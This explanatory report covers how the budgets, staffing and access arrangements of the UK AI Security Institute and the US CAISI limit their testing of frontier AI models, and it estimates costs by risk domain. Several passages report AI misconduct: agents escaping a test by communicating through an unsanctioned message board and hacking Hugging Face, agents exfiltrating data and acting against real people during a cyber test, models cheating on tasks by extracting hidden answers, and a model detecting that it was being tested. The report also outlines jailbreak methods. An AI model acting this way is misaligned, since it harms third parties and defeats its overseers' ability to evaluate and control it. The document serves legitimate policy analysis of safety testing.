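# How budgets and staffing shape what government AI safety institutes can test

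## What are government AI safety institutes, and what counts as testing a risk?

Government AI safety institutes test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and report their findings to the rest of government. Most of their work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time. A handful of private companies build these models. The two best-known institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Singapore and several other countries run smaller ones.

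Both institutes date from November 2023. Britain announced its institute at the AI safety summit it hosted that month at Bletchley Park. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, under an executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Baroness Lloyd (2026), in the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*, called AISI the first state-backed organisation of its kind and claimed that other countries had modelled theirs on it. This is the British government's own account, though the order of events supports it.

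Developers learn much of what a new model can do only by testing it. Governments wanted this knowledge too, because officials who had to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon had little to rely on beyond the developer's word. The AI Security Institute describes its purpose as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It is a research organisation and has no power to license or ban a model.

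### Official tasks and parent departments

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, technology secretary Peter Kyle (2025) argued that the new name fitted the staff's existing work on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said that freedom of speech, bias and discrimination were outside the institute's work. He also gave it a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country, and a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. He added that models themselves might pose risks without any malicious person involved, and called the institute critical to understanding those risks.

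AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office. It long belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and still described itself that way in June 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet dated 22 July, reports that the Prime Minister broke up that department and assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), sent by the chair of the science committee on 4 September, is addressed to an AI minister who sat in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. (ARIA is a public research funder.) On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced AISI's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

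CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

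The latest change of name left the official duties almost unchanged. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the one in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also examine foreign systems for backdoors and covert behaviour, track the international competition in AI, help industry write voluntary standards, and oppose foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome. Testing for danger is thus one of several jobs, and two of the five CAISI focus areas that NIST (2026) summarised in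 March concerned the adoption of American AI at home and abroad.

Who directs the centre day to day is less clear. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). At the time, in early November, the centre had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director.

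### Access by consent

Neither institute can require a developer to provide a model before its release, so pre-deployment testing depends on the developer's agreement. CAISI signed agreements for such testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. AISI relies on similar cooperation. In its September letter, the Commons committee asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it is also voluntary, and according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the public had still not seen it on 10 September.

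The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report publicly on safety evaluations. These requirements do not give AISI or CAISI the right to examine unreleased models.

The developer's consent matters less after release, when an institute can use a model as any customer would. It needs no permission to test an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its open release in June 2026. But findings made after release come too late to delay the launch, and the version of a closed model that customers get has its protections switched on. A developer that grants early access can set the terms, including how many days the institute has and which version of the model it tests.

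### The risk domains

Institutes divide their work into risk domains, each a class of harm that they test for as a unit. The domain boundaries differ slightly between institutes.

To test whether a model can carry out a cyber attack, a tester gives it one employee's stolen password on a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and observes whether it can reach the customer database. Chemical and biological weapons usually form one domain, where the worry is that a model could help people who lack training. For example, a person with little laboratory experience might describe a synthesis that keeps failing, and the model might find the mistake.

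Nuclear and radiological weapons raise similar questions, such as whether a model could help a group handle stolen radioactive material for a dirty bomb. Neither Kyle's statement nor CAISI's list of duties names this domain, although both only give examples. It is also awkward to test in the open, because much of the information needed to mark answers right or wrong is classified. CAISI's instructions to work with the Department of Energy are relevant because the department oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories.

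Loss of control covers harm from a model that acts against the intentions of the people running it. For this risk, AISI asks whether systems can copy themselves, carry out AI research on their own, or evade attempts to control them. The Commons committee's letter describes a real case from July 2026, in which several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets.

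Safeguard testing measures how well a model's protections withstand attempts to obtain harmful help. A tester might take a request that the model refuses, recast it as a scene in a novel, and keep varying it until the model answers. This requires the version the public will get, whereas a test of dangerous capability works best with the protections off, since a refusal hides what the model can do. An institute therefore needs both versions to do both kinds of testing well. NIST notes that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

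The last domain is persuasion and wider social harm, including fraud and child sexual abuse material. To test persuasion, researchers can survey people on a political question, have them talk to a model that argues one side, and survey them again. AISI lists "human influence" among its research areas, along with the resilience of critical sectors that come to depend on AI.

### Breadth, depth and a scale for comparing them

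Testing coverage includes both breadth (which domains an institute tests) and depth (how thoroughly it tests each one). Breadth is easy to find on an institute's website but is not very informative by itself. This reference measures depth on its own four-step scale, which no institute has adopted.

| Step | What the institute has done | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only named the domain in its official task | Nothing yet about any model |
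| 2 | Put automated question sets to the model | What the model knows, compared with other models |
| 3 | Given the model tasks that specialists built, and compared it with people on the same tasks | Whether the model works at the level of a novice or an expert |
| 4 | Placed the model in a realistic environment, or run a trial with human participants | Whether the model can carry an attack through, or how much it helps a person to do so |

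The steps rank methods, but a method can be badly applied, so a test should ultimately be judged on whether it is credible, meaning that its method, expertise and effort are sufficient for the result to inform a decision. Credibility is harder to establish for negative results. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or a version that refuses. The reliability of a "no danger" finding therefore depends on how thoroughly the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

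The scale also covers only work that institutes make public. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on particular systems. A low step for CAISI in a domain may therefore understate what it has done there.

NIST treats the second and fourth steps separately, with a draft guide for each. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers automated question sets and similar tests, and was open for comment until March 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) did not follow until 24 November. It covers how to measure uplift, which is the improvement in people's performance when they have a model to help them.

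### Two ways to test chemistry

Two tests in the same domain can differ greatly, as chemistry shows. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions developed with CAISI. Experts selected the questions, which cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that they answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best model about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions that they themselves had flagged as potentially dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harm. That result concerns safeguards. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn tests that are widely distributed.

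Suppose one institute runs such a set, at step 2. A second institute, at step 4, recruits novices and gives half of them a model and the other half only a web search. Everyone then attempts a harmless laboratory procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. If $p_1$ is the share who succeed with the model and $p_0$ is the share who succeed without it, the uplift is $p_1 - p_0$.

The first institute gets a precise score of 67% on 600 questions, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way if we treat the questions as a random sample of the subject. But the test doesn't measure how much the model helps people. A model could score high and provide no uplift if novices lack the manual skill to use its answers or could have found the same facts online. Even with a middling score, it could provide a large uplift if it happens to be good at the one step where novices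 get stuck.

Both institutes could truthfully say that they test chemical risk. The second measures the right quantity but may measure it imprecisely. In an invented example with 20 people in each group, two succeed in the group without the model and five in the group with it. The uplift is 15 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +38, so the trial cannot distinguish a harmless model from a very worrying one. At the same success rates, the institute would need about 107 people in each group to bring the margin down to 10 points either way.

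### What a test consumes

The first input is technical staff, the researchers and engineers who build and run tests. AISI reports having more than 100. They need domain specialists, such as chemists, virologists or professional penetration testers, to write realistic tasks and judge the answers. Many of these specialists work for other agencies. CAISI convenes experts from across government in the TRAINS Taskforce, and Kyle named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among AISI's partners.

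Each attempt at a task requires computing power. The cost of an attempt depends largely on its token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write during it. Testers repeat attempts because a model may fail a task nine times and succeed on the tenth. AISI has priority access to Britain's public AI computing programme.

The other inputs require more than money. Developers must agree to give access to their models. Testers must pass vetting to get security clearances, and without clearance they may not be allowed to see the information needed to tell a dangerous answer from a merely plausible one. Physical facilities include wet laboratories for biology and chemistry trials, secure rooms for classified work, and isolated computer systems for testing agents that might attack real targets. An institute can borrow some of these from a defence laboratory or an intelligence agency if the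 owner is willing to share them.

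## What does a credible test cost in each risk domain?

The cost of a test depends mostly on its method. An institute can put a ready-made set of questions to a model for less than $100. A laboratory trial with human participants takes months and probably costs more than $1 million. Few tests have a published total cost, but many have published quantities (attempts, tokens, hours of people's time) from which we can roughly estimate it. The estimates below assume that a specialist costs an institute $100 an hour, including overheads, and works 1,800 hours a year.

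Naming a domain in an official task, step 1 on the coverage scale, costs nothing. At step 2, automated question sets, almost all the money goes into writing the questions. If an expert and a reviewer together spent four hours on each of DualChem's 600 chemistry questions, the set cost about $240,000. Running one model on the whole set at 5,000 tokens per question takes 3 million tokens, which costs $75 at $25 per million tokens. The institute can reuse the set on every later model as long as the questions stay secret. So an institute with very little money can cover many domains at step 2, particularly if somebody else wrote the questions. Costs differ much more between domains at steps 3 and 4.

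### Cyber attack

The best public figures are for cyber. AISI tests individual skills, such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, with a suite of 96 self-contained tasks. It uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, these include 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience and 8 that typically require ten or more years of experience in the field.

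To express a model's ability in human terms (step 3), testers need people to attempt the same tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings for those. One expert would need at least 48 hours to complete all six, so five experts would need at least 240 hours, which would cost about $24,000. AISI could afford that, but people with ten years' experience in cyber security are hard to get for a week.

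"The Last Ones" is AISI's main step 4 test. The institute's specialists built a simulated company network of about 20 machines on four subnets, with vulnerabilities arranged into a chain of 32 steps. The model begins with access to one part of the network and has to survey its surroundings, then move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. An attempt ends when the model has taken over the network or used up its token budget, which is 100 million tokens in the full version.

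AISI has given most recent models ten attempts. Older ones got less. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* lists fifteen attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but five up to 100 million, and GPT-4o never got more than 10 million. The table gives the main results from 2026, including those for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that AISI and CAISI tested together in July.

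| Model | Result published | Attempts completed | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | July | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

CAISI (2026) adds in its account of the Kimi K3 test that the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps and that the best two had completed the range in 6 and 7 of their ten attempts.

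Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model can complete a range. If a model completes three of them, the 95% interval for its true completion rate is about 11% to 60%; if it completes six, the interval is about 31% to 83%. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be due to chance, although the later version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one could not. A model that fails all ten attempts might still succeed about a quarter of the time. The Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab also found that results varied greatly between runs when it tested frontier systems on its own open set of ranges in *AgentCyberRange* (2026).

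The range is also easier than a real target because it has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. From the completed attempts, AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

None of AISI's posts on these results gives the cost of building the range. If three specialists spent six months on it, the range would have cost about $270,000. That investment loses value quickly. No model had completed "The Last Ones" before April 2026, but by late July four publicly released closed models and one Chinese model had. AISI wrote in April that undefended environments would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it is now building ranges with monitoring and live incident response. An institute that wants to stay at step 4 in cyber has to keep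 paying specialists to build harder ranges.

The cost of a cyber test also includes isolated systems to contain the models and staff to watch them. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, and that some agents had taken action against real people and organisations.

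### AISI's warning about cheap tests

A well-built test can still mislead if the model runs out of tokens. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI warned of this on 3 July and conceded that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

The evidence came mainly from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the institute's own researchers. The study ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five public benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five more without feedback. The limit was 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, which is ten to a thousand times the usual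 default. A model could keep submitting new answers, and when its working text grew too long, it summarised the earlier part and continued. The study also included cyber results that AISI had already collected from ten models on 71 narrow tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and from five models on "The Last Ones".

More tokens helped in some fields and did almost nothing in others. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. Scores on two software benchmarks also rose little beyond the largest budgets other evaluators already use. In cyber, all ten models were still improving on the narrow tasks at the 50-million-token limit, so their scores were lower bounds.

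AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the briefing that included the warning, uses these results to measure how much a small budget misses. It compares models by their 80% time horizon, the length of task (in a human expert's time) at which a model succeeds four times in five. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the best models' horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also looked faster at the larger budget, where the trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. No model could solve about 8% of the tasks until the budget reached 10 million tokens, and none completed "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million.

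Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI finds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. Doubling a task's length multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2.

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. The 14-hour horizon is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite in May took 12 hours. The average gain on FrontierMath rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models. The cyber data did not come from the controlled experiment, so McFadyen and colleagues leave them out of their analysis of feedback. The direction of the effect in cyber still looks solid. AISI might be expected to like a finding that justifies more money for computing, but the researchers also reported the fields where more tokens were useless.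 The security company Irregular, which limited the number of turns a model could take instead of its tokens, got a similar result in joint work that AISI published in March.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for comparisons over time, because without it the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate their horizon. A small token budget also approximates what a criminal with little money could do, while a large one is closer to what a state could do.

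### A worked example

The computing bill for a test is the number of attempts, times the tokens per attempt, times the price per token. AISI puts the cost of one attempt at "The Last Ones" with 100 million tokens at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at the developer's advertised prices. That is $0.85 per million tokens. For ten attempts:

| | Attempts | Tokens per attempt | Price per million tokens | Total |
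|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 10 | 10 million | $0.85 | $85 |
| Large budget | 10 | 100 million | $0.85 | $850 |

The small test would have saved $765, but every model AISI has tried would have scored zero out of ten on it. That includes the version of Mythos Preview that completes the range in more than half its attempts when given 100 million tokens, so the small test would have wrongly indicated no danger.

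Even $850 of testing is too little to provide strong evidence that a model can't complete the range. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time, an institute needs 59 attempts without a success, which would cost about $5,000. Costs also vary widely between models. AISI estimates $46 per attempt for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten attempts with DeepSeek cost about $12.

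Costs rise when an institute runs its whole suite. Five attempts at each of AISI's 96 narrow tasks use at most 1.2 billion tokens with a limit of 2.5 million per attempt, and at most 24 billion with a limit of 50 million. At the same price per token, that is about $1,000 or $20,400 for each model. These figures are rough because an attempt can stop early when the model succeeds, and short tasks may cost more per token than long ones. Comparing ten models at the higher limit costs about $200,000, more than a specialist's annual salary and overheads. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves money by stopping a test once its estimates are precise enough.

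Computing for a single range costs little compared with the people who build the range, but it becomes a serious expense when testers run many long tasks on many models.

### Biology and chemistry

In biology, for example, an institute might want to go beyond question sets. Frontier models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, but those results don't establish how much the models help a novice in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this question so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

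The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the kind used for moderately hazardous organisms. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and nobody told the participants which reagents or methods to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

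The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a measured uplift of −1.4 percentage points. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by three quarters and with models more than doubling it.

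A trial of 153 people gives such a wide interval because the precision of a ratio depends mainly on how many people succeed. The standard error of its logarithm is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}-\frac{1}{77}+\frac{1}{5}-\frac{1}{76}} \approx 0.65$$

and nearly all of it comes from the 4 and the 5. The interval then stretches from the measured ratio divided by about 3.6 to the measured ratio multiplied by 3.6, which is close to what Hong and colleagues obtained with a more exact method. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At those rates the same number of people would have given a factor of about 1.7. The tasks turned out to be much harder for novices than pilot tests and experts had suggested.

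If 6% of novices succeed without a model and 12% succeed with one, the trial would have needed about 385 people in each group to detect the difference by the statistical standard the researchers had set. That is five times as many as it had.

In the trial, 68.8% of the model group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So models of that generation probably provide a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

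The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded Hong and colleagues' trial together with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The paper's main text gives no total cost, but we can estimate part of it. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours across the group. At $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000. Ten staff working on the trial for six months would add $900,000, bringing the total to roughly $1.4 million before laboratory space, equipment and reagents. In a trial five times the size, participants' pay alone would be about $2.3 million.

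Such trials are also slow. The last session took place in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, by which time developers had released several newer models. An institute can't run a trial like this in the few days or weeks it might have with an unreleased model. It can only run one occasionally and use cheaper tests in between to judge whether the answer has changed.

Step 3 is a middle option. Specialists write problems like those a working virologist meets, experts attempt them under the same conditions as the model, and other experts mark both sets of answers. If five experts attempt each of thirty problems, and each attempt takes a day, the work would take about 1,200 hours and cost $120,000. Chemistry needs similar specialists. A step 4 trial in chemistry would need a harmless stand-in for a dangerous synthesis, and choosing a good one requires someone who knows the dangerous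 synthesis.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Running 500 nuclear questions on one model, at 5,000 tokens each, would cost only about $60 at the price assumed for DualChem. But the test also needs people who know the right answers, and for weapon design most of them work in government weapons programmes. American law treats information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it is created, whoever creates it.

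The need for security clearance affects every stage of a test. A physicist without clearance can write questions from textbooks, but a good score on those shows only that the model has learned textbook material. The questions that would separate a dangerous model from a harmless one concern details that governments keep secret, and even a list of those questions is sensitive because readers could learn from it which details matter. Marking the answers also requires clearance, and a cleared tester may not be allowed to tell the developer which answers were correct.

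An institute can run an open-weight model on a secure government computer. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so the institute can't test it with classified material unless the developer provides a copy or a connection that the government has approved. A credible nuclear test therefore requires cleared specialists, a secure place to work and a cooperative developer, and more money for computing wouldn't replace any of them. The practical solution is to work with the agencies that already employ the specialists, as CAISI can with the Department of Energy.

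The risk from radiological weapons is somewhat easier to test because much of the relevant knowledge, such as how hospitals and factories handle radioactive sources, isn't secret. Radiation safety specialists could write and grade a step 3 test. Institutes can't run a realistic trial with human participants for nuclear weapons, and a radiological trial could cover only planning or work with harmless substitutes.

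### Loss of control

To assess the risk of loss of control, testers need one set of tests for what a model could do without supervision and another for whether it would act against instructions.

Measuring ability requires long tasks. AISI uses tasks in three areas: basic skills that a dangerous system would need, simplified AI research, and simplified self-replication. As in cyber, people must be timed on each task. Long tasks are becoming scarce. When METR (2026), an American non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated that the model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. The model also cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside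 the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

A suite that could measure such models would need tasks that take a person a week. Timing three experts on each of twenty 40-hour tasks takes 2,400 hours and costs $240,000. The cost of running the model is no longer negligible either. AISI has observed that week-long work needs billions of tokens. At 2 billion tokens per attempt, five attempts at each task use 200 billion tokens, which cost $170,000 per model at the price in the worked example. Testing two models therefore costs more than timing the experts.

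To test what a model would choose to do, staff must carefully build an environment in which it could misbehave and doesn't detect that it is being watched. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its own test systems had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. Staff must also check the records of what the model did, because a score doesn't reveal cheating, and AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. If a specialist spends an hour checking each of 200 attempts, at $100 an hour, the checking costs $20,000.

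### Safeguards

The cost of testing safeguards depends on how good they are. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks during the joint test by AISI and CAISI, so the testers needed no special technique. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

A well-defended model is harder to test. Suppose testers try a harmful request 3,000 times in different forms and the model refuses every time. By the usual statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one such request in 1,000 would get through. The computing costs little, but the estimate applies only if real attackers draw their requests from the same pool. Real attackers learn from each refusal and look for a weakness that nobody has tried, so the value of the result depends on the skill of the people who devised the attacks. Four skilled testers working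 full time for three weeks would cost about $48,000, and they would also need a biologist or a chemist to judge whether an answer they extracted was useful to an attacker.

Such people are scarce, but automation may let institutes replace some of their work with computing. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These are prompts that defeat a model's protections across many different requests. An institute still needs the developer's permission to test this way, because the company's monitoring would otherwise flag the testers as attackers and the company might close their accounts.

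### Persuasion and wider social harm

Persuasion tests need large numbers of ordinary people. In a typical before-and-after survey, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and only half of them talk to the model in between. Answers to such questions vary a lot between people, so small effects need big samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of $d$ points, the number of participants in each group must be about

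$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 3 points requires about 1,090 people in each group. A difference of 1 point, which might be all that separates two models, requires about 9,800.

Online recruitment keeps this affordable. If each participant spends 15 minutes and receives $3, the smaller study costs about $6,500 in payments and the larger about $59,000. Staff time for design, ethical review and analysis is extra. A follow-up survey a month later would show whether people's opinions stayed changed. For the comparison with human persuaders at step 3, an institute also has to hire skilled persuaders. The larger difficulty is realism, since someone paid to listen to a chatbot for 15 minutes may react differently from someone who comes across it on social media.

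Other harms in this domain raise other obstacles. A test that might produce child sexual abuse images needs legal authority before it needs money.

### The scarcest input in each domain

The published entries below are figures reported by an institute or a research team. The estimates depend on the assumptions above and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Domain | Scarcest input | Cost or quantity | Basis |
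|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Specialists who can build harder ranges | $85 for one attempt at "The Last Ones" with Claude Opus 4.6 | Published by AISI |
| | | $270,000 to build a range | Estimated |
| Biology and chemistry | Participants and laboratory time | 153 people, 39 sessions of four hours | Published by Hong and colleagues |
| | | $1.4 million for a trial of that size, before laboratory costs | Estimated |
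| Nuclear and radiological | Cleared specialists and classified knowledge | $60 of computing for a question set; the specialists are hard to get at any price | Estimated |
| Loss of control | Week-long tasks with human timings | $240,000 for the timings, plus $170,000 of computing per model | Estimated |
| Safeguards | Skilled attackers, with the developer's permission | $48,000 for four testers over three weeks | Estimated |
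| Persuasion | Large numbers of participants in realistic conditions | $6,500 to $59,000 in payments | Estimated |

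## How much money do the British and American institutes have?

AISI has about £66 million a year, or $88 million at $1.34 to the pound, the rate Reid (2026) used in October in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. CAISI has between $10 million and $15 million, depending on how one counts a temporary loan. A biology laboratory trial at the estimated $1.4 million would therefore take about 14% of CAISI's regular annual funding, but less than 2% of AISI's.

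Both budgets may grow. The British government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026. The Trump administration asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget for the fiscal year that began the same month, but in late November the US government was still funded by a stopgap law.

### AISI's funding since 2023

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. This was start-up money for a new organisation, and any annual budget worked out from it would be a guess.

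As of June 2026, the AI Security Institute listed its budget as £66 million per financial year (April to March in Britain). It didn't specify which year the figure covered, but it mentioned "long-term resourcing commitments".

Those commitments probably include the research settlement of 30 October 2025, in which the government set its research bodies' funding for the four years from April 2026 to March 2030. AISI's share is £240 million, an average of £60 million a year, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*.

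Four years at £66 million would come to £264 million, £24 million more than the settlement. The £66 million may be the figure for 2025/26, in which case ministers had planned a cut of about 9% before accounting for inflation. Or AISI may receive some money from outside the research and development budget, since the settlement covers only that budget.

The latest sum came on 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists "an additional £120 million investment in the AI Security Institute" without a period. The same list spreads £23 million for another new body, the AI Economics Institute, over three years. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* repeats the £120 million, also without dates. What AISI can spend each year depends heavily on the missing period:

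| Assumption | AISI's average annual budget | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| The £240 million settlement alone | £60 million | $80 million |
| The extra £120 million covers the same four years | £90 million | $121 million |
| The extra £120 million covers the three years from April 2027 | £100 million in those years | $134 million |

If AISI's true funding level in 2025/26 was £66 million, it needs £24 million of the new £120 million just to stay at that level until 2030, which leaves £96 million for growth.

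A total of £360 million for AISI was already circulating in May 2026. This is exactly the sum of the £240 million settlement and the £120 million addition, but the Treasury didn't announce the addition until October. Ministers may have agreed the money by May and held back the announcement, or the match may be a coincidence. Other obvious combinations don't match, since the settlement comes to £340 million with the 2023 start-up money and £306 million with one year at £66 million. Adding October's £120 million to the May figure would give £480 million, but this could count the same money twice. The two official announcements support a total of £360 million, most or all of it for the years to March 2030.

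### Testing, grants and computing

AISI spends only part of this on testing models. It also researches how to make models safer, advises the rest of government and gives grants to outside researchers. According to its website in June, these grants totalled more than £15 million. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, funds research into making AI systems behave as people intend and has awarded £27 million, part of which came from outside backers.

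Even if AISI had paid the whole £27 million in grants itself over two years, it would have had £52.5 million a year left, or about $70 million, which is seven times CAISI's $10 million. The grants therefore explain only a small part of the difference between the institutes. It would be more useful to know how much AISI spends on testing and how much on its own safety research, but the same people often do both. For example, researchers develop techniques for breaking through a model's safeguards and then use them as tests.

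AISI also receives computing in kind. It has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, but it shares the programme with many other researchers, so this figure should not be added to its budget. AISI can use public supercomputers to run open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and to train models for its own experiments. To test a closed model, it has to pay for the tokens or persuade the developer to waive the charge.

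AISI can easily afford most tests. By the earlier estimate, running its full set of narrow cyber tasks on ten models at the higher token limit would cost about $200,000, which is 0.2% of AISI's $88 million and 2% of CAISI's $10 million.

### What Congress gives CAISI

Congress sets CAISI's funding each fiscal year, which runs from October to September (fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026). According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. Its funding has therefore lost value to inflation, while the models it might test have become more numerous and more capable.

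Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending bill. Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and said that "up to" $10 million was for expanding this work through CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI less without disobeying Congress. An April 2026 letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations treats the $10 million as part of the $55 million and asks for both to increase.

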